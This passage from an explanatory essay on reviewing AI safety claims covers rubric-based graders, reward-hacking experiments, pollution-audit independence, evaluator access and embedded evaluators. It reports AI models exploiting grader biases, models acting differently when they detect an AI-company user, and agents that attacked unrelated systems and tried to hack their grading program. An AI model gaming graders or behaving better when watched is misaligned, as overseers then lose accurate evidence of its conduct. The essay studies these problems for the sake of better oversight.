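A better defence is that a written argument gives critics something to attack. Critics of OpenAI's o3 report could only point out that the reasoning was missing. DeepMind's writers may have been just as biased, but they set out their reasoning, and six outsiders working part-time found a doubtful premise and produced a counterexample.

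This defence works only if someone attacks the argument, which QinetiQ didn't do. The evidence on both sides consists largely of accidents and worked examples, which can't show how often safety cases prevent harm.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues followed Leveson's suggestion that reviewers try to show that a system is unsafe. They wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that DeepMind had relied too much on test results, on human oversight, and on evidence about the model without evidence about the organisation running it. They also advise reviewers to consider estimating the remaining risk themselves before reading the developer's estimate, so that they do not anchor on it.

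## Automated graders that reward the appearance of an answer

Six people worked part-time for three months to review DeepMind's safety case, and few safety documents will ever get that much attention. A language model can go through the same pages in minutes. AI developers already use language models to score other models' answers in tests and during training, and these automated graders usually use a rubric.

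### How a rubric grader works

The grader receives a task, an answer and a list of criteria. It marks each criterion pass or fail, and a simple formula turns the marks into a score:

score = total weight of the criteria passed ÷ total weight of all the criteria

Suppose a regulator uses a grader to assess the invented developer's report on its filter test. The log shows two runs. During the first, the filter crashed and let every later request through. Staff restarted the filter, reran the test and reported only the second run.

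| Criterion | Weight | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the number of test requests | 2 | Pass |
| Defines a block | 2 | Pass |
| Discusses the limits of the evaluation | 3 | Pass |
| Reports the failed run recorded in the log | 3 | Fail |

The report scores 7 out of 10. It passes the criterion on limits because it contains the sentence "no test can cover every possible request", which the developer could have written without running any tests. The last criterion requires the report to agree with the log, so it checks substance, but only if the grader has the log.

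If the regulator's pass mark is 70%, the report passes because points for the easy criteria make up for the missing run. To prevent this, the regulator would have to make the last criterion compulsory.

Most of the evidence about such graders comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Over hundreds of rounds, the model can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score goes up but the quality it is supposed to measure does not.

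Ordinary review puts less pressure on a grader, but a developer can add pressure by revising a report until it passes. Suppose a grader passes 95% of reports whose main claim is true and 5% of those whose main claim is false, a likelihood ratio of 19. If the developer can try 20 drafts in private, and the grader's errors are independent, a report with a false claim will pass at least once about 64% of the time. A report with a true claim will almost always pass, so the ratio falls to about 1.6. Real errors on similar drafts would not be independent, so the drop would be smaller.

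### Credit that stronger judges reject

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to answer medical and scientific questions. Each training run used a single grader for all its scores, either GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap and fairly weak, or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B.

A panel of three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training. On answers from the untrained model, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of scientific ones. The strong grader agreed on about 92% of both.

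Every 25 rounds of training, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training grader had just started to pass. They calculated what share of these, by weight, all three judges rejected:

| Training grader | Medical questions | Scientific questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The starting figures partly reflect ordinary mistakes, which a grader makes even when nothing is exploiting it. The rise is stronger evidence of exploitation, because the weak grader's scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off. If the model had only run out of real improvements, random errors would have made up a bigger share of the new passes, but both sets of scores should have levelled off.

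HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, provided a separate test. The model trained with the weak grader did best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The one trained with the strong grader was still improving when training ended. Mahmoud and colleagues could do only one training run for each combination of grader and subject, so chance may have affected the exact figures.

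They then sorted 53,447 undeserved passes by cause. In 36.0% of them, the grader passed an answer that met only some parts of a criterion. In 34.6%, it gave credit for something the answer had implied or left out. In the remaining 29.4%, it accepted a related idea, or merely the right topic, in place of the specific point. A hurried human reviewer could easily make the same mistakes, for example by passing a report that gives a sample size but doesn't justify it, when the criterion asks for both.

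The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that rubric grading in general has these weaknesses. Both graders came from OpenAI, though, so graders from other companies might fail differently.

### Faults that the rubric omits

Even a perfect grader can't make up for a poor rubric. In the medical run with the strong grader, the three judges compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it.

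The judges also rated the answers on a seven-point scale. Training improved only one of the five ratings:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The rubrics are a likely cause. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight was on things an answer should contain, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% was on avoiding faults, including false statements. A rubric's writer can list the facts a good answer should mention much more easily than all the ways an answer could mislead. Over the training run, the share of content criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of fault-avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers grew longer and contained more false claims.

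This evidence is correlational, since Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a model on rebalanced rubrics to see whether the problem went away. The judges were also asked to rate conciseness, which may have counted against the longer answers.

A rubric built from a list of required sections would have the same imbalance. A developer could score higher by adding a paragraph on every topic, and would lose no points if a figure in one of them were false.

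### Training with a known bias

Language models have biases as judges. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists several that earlier researchers had found, including a preference for long answers. This preference would have favoured the trained model in the medical run, which makes the panel's verdict there more convincing.

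In normal training, several biases act at once and nobody knows an answer's true quality, so it is hard to tell what a model has exploited. Wang and colleagues built a test environment called CHERRL that adds one known bias to the scoring. One grader scores each answer in the usual way. A second adds 0.5 to the score if the answer contains a particular irrelevant feature, such as praise of itself. The researchers trained a small model on the combined score and tracked the two parts separately.

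They tried four features on each of two kinds of task, following instructions and answering health questions. In six of the eight cases, the model learned to exploit the bonus, at points between steps 68 and 478. The combined score then kept climbing while the ordinary score stalled or fell. In the other two cases, the model didn't learn to exploit the bonus, possibly because it so rarely produced the feature by chance that training had little to reinforce.

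In two of the three health runs where exploitation occurred, the model still finished with a higher HealthBench score than it had before training. It started at 42.8 and reached 47.4 when trained with an unbiased grader. The two runs ended at 43.2 and 44.4, so a developer that looked only for a decline would have missed the problem in them. In the third run, which had a bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1.

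The experiments show that a bias in the grader can cause reward hacking. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens in practice, because a bonus of 0.5 is large. The researchers counted any answer with an ordinary score above 0.5 as a success.

The model tended to exploit a feature sooner if that feature often appeared in good answers early in training. This finding is tentative because it rests on only six cases, but it is worrying for safety reviewers. Careful evaluators usually discuss the limits of their tests, so a grader that gives too much credit for such discussion may be especially easy to exploit.

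### How accurately graders read long records

Safety reviewers often have to read long records of an AI system's actions to find out what it did. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models as graders. Their benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 items, each with one criterion, one piece of work by an AI system and a human verdict on whether the work meets it.

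The score is the average of how often the grader passes work that meets the criterion and how often it fails work that doesn't. Guessing gives 50. Lengths are in tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

| Type of work | Average length | Best model | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports | 7,100 tokens | 94.7 | 94.5 |
| Records of AI agents writing software | 49,400 tokens | 89.4 | 90.5 |

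The best graders were therefore about as accurate as trained people. A grader scoring 89.4 would still get about two marks wrong in a rubric of 20 criteria. If its false-pass and false-fail rates were equal, a single pass would have a likelihood ratio of about 8.4. That is fairly strong evidence, but only that the work meets the criterion as written. Even a flawless grader would have passed the filter report for discussing the limits of its evaluation.

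In one example, a user asked an AI assistant to reveal a secret key. The assistant rightly refused, but in doing so it disclosed a confidential instruction. The criterion prohibited disclosing such instructions, but the grader passed the response because the assistant had refused to reveal the key.

Peng and colleagues found that graders differ in strictness, depending on the work they grade. GPT-5.4 was strict with the agents' records, often treating optional steps as compulsory, but more lenient with research reports. Claude Opus 4.7 showed the opposite pattern. A developer allowed to choose its own grader could pick a lenient one, as a company might pick a friendly auditor.

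These figures may slightly overstate how well graders perform. The researchers removed about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, and they did not test the graders on work from models trained to exploit them. On the other hand, companies have since released stronger models.

### Graders as reviewers of safety work

Judging whether a safety argument holds up is harder than checking whether a report mentions a failed run. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) asked four language models to review assurance cases, the broader family of structured arguments that includes safety cases. They took published cases from fields such as healthcare and cars and converted the diagrams into text. Each model then applied the four stages of Kelly's review process, from understanding the argument to looking for defeaters. It rated each case from 1 (perfect) to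 5 (totally flawed), and in some versions of the experiment it also followed set steps for describing problems and suggesting fixes.

DeepSeek-R1 produced the best reviews, followed by GPT-4.1. The models found some real weaknesses, but they also invented problems and made comments too general to help the writer. Yu and colleagues concluded that people still need to refine the results. Current models would probably do better.

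The scoring method is a more lasting limitation. The researchers measured whether a review was coherent, useful and informative, but a review can be all three and still miss a false claim in the document. The models also worked from the text of the argument, so they could notice that a claim had no evidence but could not discover that a test log was wrong.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests a different kind of judgement, the ability to predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. A language model wrote the proposals, and the researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps only the 92 pairs of proposals whose final scores differed by at least two points out of five and about which the researchers felt strongly confident.

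Other researchers' scores matched these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so even that result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Nearly all the other models were closer to 50%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Baig and colleagues think future models could catch up with the researchers.

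The comparison may be unfair to the models, which had no colleague to talk to. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* doubted that either the researchers or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The best model also did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions.

Models look much stronger when experiments can show who is right. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had models design a series of experiments on eight AI research problems and learn from the results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each problem, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. The low scores on TASTE may therefore reflect difficulty predicting experts' opinions more than weak research ability in general.

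Compliance review includes both kinds of question. Whether a report matches a log has a definite answer, and RuVerBench suggests that good models check this sort of thing about as well as people do. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable is closer to the questions in TASTE, and a regulator has little reason to trust a grader's verdict on that alone. Neither benchmark measures how many false claims in a safety document a grader would miss. To find out, someone would have to plant errors and count how many the grader missed, as with any other reviewer.

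### Making automated review more reliable

Human review of long records is slow. Labelling RuVerBench took about 500 hours of skilled work, or roughly 12 minutes per item, including second opinions and resolving disagreements. Yu and colleagues report that the safety case for one air traffic control system runs to more than 500 pages and refers to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers facing this much material may end up reviewing its presentation because working out the argument takes so long. An automated grader can go through all of it and apply the same criteria throughout.

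An automated grader may still give different answers when asked the same question twice. Peng and colleagues found that taking a majority vote among several answers from the same model helps, and that most of the gain comes from the first three to five votes. Further votes don't correct mistakes the model makes every time.

A better grader is the remedy with the clearest evidence. Mahmoud and colleagues compared two graders, and the weaker one gave seven times as many undeserved passes. The stronger one costs substantially more to run, which is partly why developers keep using weak ones. Even with a good model, reviewers can lose accuracy if they save money by grading several criteria together. When Peng and colleagues gave graders four or five criteria at once for the agents' records, every model they tried did worse, often by more than 10 points, than when it marked one criterion at a time.

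Mixed panels are promising because different models make different mistakes. Among three leading graders in RuVerBench, the average overlap in errors was only 16.1% for research reports and 20.6% for agents' records. A regulator could accept the marks that all three graders agree on and send the rest to a person. The panel in the medical and scientific experiments agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other. But a panel misses the same problems as a single grader if nobody gives it the log, or if the rubric doesn't cover false statements.

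Tying criteria to records addresses that problem but makes grading less accurate. Even the best graders made about twice as many errors on the long records as on the shorter reports. Splitting the task should help. The regulator could have the grader list the failed runs in the log and then look for each one in the filter report, rather than asking it whether the report covers every failed run. That would also avoid criteria with several parts, which caused the largest group of errors in the training experiments. No one in these studies tested record-based criteria against a developer trying to get a false report through.

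One remedy, described in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), is to leave out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the model never trains on exactly the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead proposes repairing a rubric's defects before training starts. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that a developer can monitor without a second grader. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely the model would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This measure rose and fell with the panel's scores in all four main runs, and peaked within 100 steps of the scores' peak. An outside reviewer could use this measure only with access to the model's internal probabilities.

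A second grader can also check the first one's work. In *Rubric Dropout*, a stronger model from another family marks the same answers every 20 training steps, and the researchers record the share of criteria that the first grader passed and the second rejected. A regulator with limited time should concentrate these checks on high scores, because a developer that exploits a grader gets passes it doesn't deserve. Even a small sample can be informative. If one in five of a grader's passes is wrong, a person who carefully rechecks ten at random has about an 89% chance of finding at least one mistake.

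## The reviewer's independence, access and power to secure a response

Any reviewer, including a person who rechecks a grader's passes, also needs a reason to report mistakes. If the developer chose the reviewer and pays the fee, the reviewer can lose next year's contract by reporting an unwelcome finding. The developer may also refuse access to the filter or the test log, or leave only a few days for the review before launch. If nobody is likely to act on the result, even a skilled reviewer may decide that checking the headings is enough.

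### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In financial accounting, food safety and many other fields, a company chooses its own auditor, pays the fee and receives the report, so a strict auditor may lose clients to a lenient one. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested the effects of changing this arrangement.

In 1996, a court in the Indian state of Gujarat ordered factories likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visited the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the state's pollution control board. As safeguards, the rules required auditors to renew their certification every two years and barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors could also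 lose their certification for filing an inaccurate report.

But hardly anyone trusted the results. Plants reported paying an average of about $480 for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost around $800. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. At that price, some auditors probably skipped some measurements. The board thought the reports were useless for enforcement and gave most of them only a formal review.

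The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system in 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 continued as before. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the assignment.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These were the back-checks.
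- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at plants under the old system, where the auditors had not expected any back-checks. The researchers could then compare what auditors reported with what the colleges measured, under both systems:

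| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Assuming auditors passed every reading within the limit, they also passed about 65% of the readings above it under the old system and about 14% under the new one. The likelihood ratio of their approval thus rose from about 1.5 to about 7.

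The false readings also tended to fall just below the limit. For soot and dust, 73% of the auditors' readings under the old system were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. An auditor inventing a reading would have good reason to choose one in this range, since it passes without looking suspiciously low.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, so the researchers could compare each firm with itself. A firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit under the new system, so the improvement did not come from honest firms replacing dishonest ones.

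Higher pay can't explain much of it either. Duflo and colleagues estimated that taking the readings properly cost an auditor about $520 more than skipping them, while the average fee rose by only about $420. A typical auditor could have made more money by taking the higher fee and continuing to invent readings, but the back-checks made that risky.

### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups and found that it averaged 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower under the new system. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the drop in air pollution was smaller and not statistically significant. The average reduction was partly due to extremely high readings at a few plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the reduction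 shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they thought the high readings were genuine because those plants had a record of violations.

The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Most of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants. The board saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest auditor. The board also used its powers fairly often. In the year before the study, about 10% of the plants lost their water or electricity at least once as a penalty.

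The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Some evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped, because the pollution levels they reported under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when that pay began. But this comparison was not randomised, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the rise. Duflo and colleagues expected some of the changes to fail on their own. For example, if plants had still chosen their auditors, auditors would still have benefited from a reputation for leniency, despite the back-checks.

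Under the new system, auditors still reported too many readings just under the limit. Around 30% of plants submitted no audit in either year's round, about the same share as under the old system.

### Applying the reforms to AI

Paying reviewers from a central fund would be fairly easy in AI, since only a few developers would have to contribute. When Anthropic agreed to pay Accenture to evaluate it, it said that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. The AI Evaluator Forum wants developers to make no payment that depends on the findings, and wants evaluators to be confident of keeping their funding after an unflattering report. The second condition matters because a developer can pay a flat fee and then decline to renew the contract.

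Random assignment would be harder for AI than in the Gujarat study, where 42 audit firms, all certified to do the same job, worked at the plants in the first year. AI has far fewer qualified reviewers, and they specialise, so a random draw could send a question about viruses to experts on computer security. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role's work. Most expertise in the safety of leading models is inside the companies that build them, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026).

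A public body could also take the choice away from the company by matching each developer with a suitable reviewer, rather than assigning one at random. Anthropic has proposed a similar system for rating and assigning evaluators in future legislation. According to The Decoder, the purpose is to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which a company looks for the most lenient reviewer. With only two or three suitable reviewers for some subjects, the public body might still have little choice.

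Back-checks would work for some claims about AI but not others. Engineers agree on how to measure soot, and auditors in Gujarat filed more than 13,000 readings over the two years, enough to show which firms were biased. A second team could measure the invented filter's block rate in much the same way, but it could not remeasure a judgement that the risk of catastrophe is "very low". An evaluator that publishes three such judgements a year also produces too little data to calculate a bonus for accuracy. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) questions the state of the science as much as the evaluators' independence.

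A reviewer who takes no money can also have reasons to go easy on a developer, such as the hope of a job there. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving between AI companies and auditors. They also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and use standard contracts, which would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. They propose that auditors be overseen by a nonprofit that could revoke accreditation, similar to the one the United States set up in 2002 for auditors of public companies.

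Shared beliefs are harder to regulate than fees. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long supported work on AI risk. Such ties might make an evaluator too alarmed about AI, too lenient, or neither. A second evaluator with different backers would help readers judge whether the ties had affected the findings. The AI Evaluator Forum recommends that developers use several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements.

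### The allegations against Delve

Technology companies often need a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on their security measures, before bigger companies will buy from them. The accounting firm is supposed to design its own tests, examine the evidence and reach its own conclusion. In March 2026 an anonymous customer of Delve, which sells software for obtaining these reports, alleged that many audits of Delve's customers had not worked this way.

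In *Delve*, the customer, writing as deepdelver, accused the company of drafting auditors' test results and conclusions before any independent auditor had reviewed the evidence. Audit firms then allegedly signed the reports. The customer also described ready-made minutes, which users could adopt with a click, for board meetings that had never taken place. The allegations are based on audit reports leaked through a publicly accessible spreadsheet and on experiences that several customers shared with one another.

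According to the same account, Delve denied the allegations when customers asked about them and blamed jealous competitors. The writer is anonymous and plainly unhappy with the company, so the post alone does not establish that any audit was false. Similar wording in many reports would not prove it either, because honest auditors also use templates. Dated records would be better evidence because they could show whether a conclusion was written before the customer uploaded anything for the auditor to examine.

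If the main allegation is true, these audits were pure checks of form, since the evidence could not have changed their conclusions.

The account also describes a market similar to Gujarat's. The customer says that Delve lowered its offer from $15,000 to $6,000 during negotiations, and that the lower price included a second certification and 200 hours of penetration testing, in which experts try to break into a system. Even if everything else were free, the testing would cost only $30 an hour. Low prices should make a buyer ask what work the auditor will do, although they can also reflect efficient software. The customer did have doubts, and admits to adopting security policies known to be inaccurate because nobody had time to rewrite them. When the client mainly wants the certificate, neither the client nor the seller has much reason to insist on a proper test.

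### What developers let reviewers see

Even an honest reviewer needs access to what is being reviewed. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited model access, limited information and little time. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the word, so a developer can decide for itself what it means.

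Evaluators who want more than public access usually have to negotiate a contract. Brundage and colleagues point out that the public seldom sees the terms, and that developers can strongly influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and whether it is published. A reader of a favourable report therefore can't tell whether the evaluator chose the questions, or whether the developer kept an unfavourable one private.

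Researchers without a contract may not be able to test much. Sending dangerous biology requests to the invented filter would probably violate its terms of service. Stanford HAI describes AI companies using such terms to block safety research, or suspending the accounts of researchers who report flaws. Its researchers examined the policies of seven leading developers and recommend a "safe harbor" that would protect people who test systems in good faith.

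Developers have reasons to be cautious about giving reviewers access. A thief could steal a reviewer's copy of the model's weights, and a criminal could use an account with the safeguards switched off. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, consulted 39 experts and drew up a matrix that compares the risks of different kinds of access. A developer can use it to choose a safer arrangement that still lets the reviewer answer their question. For instance, a reviewer measuring the filter's block rate needs a test account and the log, but not the weights.

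Readers also need to know how much access a reviewer had. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest level, which they consider the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. At the second, the auditor sees more non-public material and looks at the company as a whole. At the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They wrote in January 2026 that the top two levels were not yet feasible.

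### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed much deeper access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that developers should improve AI more slowly so that safety work could keep up. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. Another was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them.

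A promise to slow down is worth little if outsiders can't verify it, so Amodei proposed that every leading developer give a team of outside evaluators continuous access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices and kept its commitments, report incidents, and assess its training process as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other companies. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, described the access as permanent.

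According to Krywko, the evaluators would get access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact material that was security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and a place to work under an arrangement that began in October. Anthropic was in early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company they evaluate and to understand how tests can mislead, for instance when a model pretends to share its developers' aims.

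Amodei compared the plan with banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because a bank supervisor answers to a public authority that can give the bank orders, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

### Objections to embedding

Chiodo thinks auditors mainly need access to people, and he called Amodei's view of what the task requires "extremely naive". He told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none. Anthropic's plan partly answers this objection, since the company wrote when announcing its work with Accenture that embedded evaluators can speak directly to employees. The AI Evaluator Forum wants these conversations to be candid and one-to-one. An engineer who might admit in private that the team reran a failed test probably wouldn't do so in front of a manager.

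Chiodo expects that auditors with a desk, a badge and an invitation to Friday drinks will make friends at the company and find it harder to criticise. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". A captured evaluator could weaken a review without hiding anything, by accepting a colleague's explanation for a missing test run when a stranger would have investigated.

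METR's record is somewhat reassuring. It criticised part of Anthropic's February risk report, and in November it thought that models might already have crossed a warning threshold. But the embedded team had started only weeks earlier, too recently for friendships to have influenced its judgement. An evaluator could reduce the risk of such influence by rotating its staff, or by having colleagues who have never worked at the company write the final conclusions. Rotation alone may not be enough, since Gujarat limited auditors to three years at a plant and still got false reports.

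Chiodo and Edwards also objected to redaction. Chiodo said that a company that reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial rather than technical. Anthropic made the redactions in METR's October assessment for commercial reasons, which partly supports her view, but METR could still publish its main conclusions.

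Some redaction is hard to avoid, and the AI Evaluator Forum would allow it for a limited time and only to protect certain interests, including security, privacy and intellectual property. It also wants evaluators to have prompt, unfiltered communication with a company's board. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the board, and sometimes to a regulator, while the public gets a redacted one. Someone outside management could then judge whether a redaction protected a secret or only spared the company embarrassment.

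Models may respond differently to an evaluator with an employee's account. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, reported an experiment in which researchers gave models the same tasks but changed who the user appeared to be. Krywko writes that the effects were small on average, but that the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the change in behaviour harder to detect.

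An embedded evaluator could therefore see better behaviour than customers do. Chiodo wants evaluators to sample what a model does when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of real use don't help anticipate new problems. Evaluators could both sample real use and test for new problems. They could also run the same test from an employee's account and an ordinary customer's to see whether the results differ.

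Even perfect access gives an evaluator only a chance to find something. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this point in its title. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, also stresses evaluators' expertise and tests that others can repeat. For example, six people with access to every file at the invented developer could still test the filter with 2,000 easy requests.

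### Short deadlines

Reviewers who are short of time tend to check form, because they can predict how long that will take. Suppose the invented developer gives a reviewer ten working days before launch. Reading the risk assessment and comparing it with a template takes two days. A fresh test of the filter would take three days to arrange access, five to write realistic requests with a biologist, two to run them and three to analyse the failures. That is 13 days, three more than the reviewer has. If access arrives late, as it often does with new software, even a smaller test may be impossible.

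The reviewer should then report that they had time to read the document but not to test the filter. This is awkward to write when the client expects an approval, and customers may not notice the difference. A reviewer who can postpone the deadline is in a much stronger position, but developers usually set the launch date.

Embedded evaluators can start work while a model is still in training. This helps because they can prepare their requests and check their access long before launch, when problems are cheaper for the developer to fix. However, a small team that has to follow training, incidents, safeguards and company commitments all at once may come to rely on summaries from the developer's staff.

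A thorough review can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or its surrounding software can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors state the conditions under which a conclusion holds, and that the conclusion lapse automatically when those conditions change. For example, an approval of the filter might apply only to version 3. If the developer loosened the filter the day after launch, customers would know that the approval no longer covered it.

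### What companies do with the findings

Even if a reviewer with independence, access and time finds that the filter stops only 80% of dangerous requests, the developer can carry on as before. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, 2026), Casper, Singh and colleagues searched for public evidence of how often AI companies act on such findings. They collected evaluation reports that government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

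| What the researchers counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings about leading models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings without a specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 |

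The researchers used the developers' own safety frameworks to decide what might be a credible hazard, so companies can't easily dismiss the findings as irrelevant to their policies. Companies had publicly responded to 25 of the significant-risk findings (14.0%), but not to the remaining 86.0%.

The definition of a response requires the company to have taken a specific step to reduce the risk, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. The company must also have documented the step publicly and explicitly attributed it to the finding. The invented developer would meet this definition if it wrote publicly that it had added a second filter because an outside tester got split-up requests past the first. A statement that it "continually improves its safeguards" would not count, nor would adding the second filter without telling anyone.

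The 86% may therefore overstate the share of findings that companies ignored. A developer may fix a weakness quietly because announcing it would help attackers, or because it doesn't want to admit the weakness existed. It may have found the problem before the outside report appeared, and so give the evaluator no credit. It may also have replaced the model with a newer one that doesn't have the problem. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings, they would have failed to act on 43% of the significant risks instead of 86%, and no one can tell from the public record which figure is closer to the truth.

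A public response also doesn't guarantee that the problem is fixed. The developer's second filter might stop the tester's 500 split requests but miss new ones. Someone has to test again after the fix, preferably the person who found the weakness.

Casper, the study's lead author, also signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter and so has publicly supported giving evaluators more power. That is a reason to examine how the team classified the findings, but it doesn't explain the lack of documented responses. Companies could challenge the result fairly easily by publishing what they did about each finding, with a delay where security required it.

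A company's silence about a finding causes problems even when the company has acted on it. Customers can't tell whether a known weakness is still there, and evaluators can't tell which of their tests made a difference. An evaluator who has received no reply to several serious findings may put less work into the next one. In Gujarat, factory owners went to court to end the audit requirement, arguing that the pollution board did not follow up on the reports. They lost, but their complaint shows that an audit achieves little when nobody uses it.

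The Belfer Center team found documented uptake in government policy for only 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action. After comparing AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, the researchers recommended formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up.

A simple version would give the invented developer 30 days to answer each serious finding in writing, either accepting it and describing a fix or rejecting it and explaining why. The evaluator would then retest the filter and publish the new block rate next to the developer's answer, so readers would see the test result even if the answer was evasive.

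Voluntary evaluators can't impose such a deadline. METR can publish what it finds at Anthropic, but it has no authority to fine the company or cut off its electricity. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposed writing embedded evaluators into law, along with requirements for risk assessments, testing and auditing.

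## Company safety frameworks and the laws that rely on them

Amodei's proposal would legally require AI companies to have independent evaluators working inside them. California's current law relies mainly on documents, especially the safety framework, which each company writes for itself and can later change.

A reviewer can check whether a company has published a safety framework, whether the company does what it promised, or whether keeping those promises would hold the risk to an acceptable level. Readers can easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

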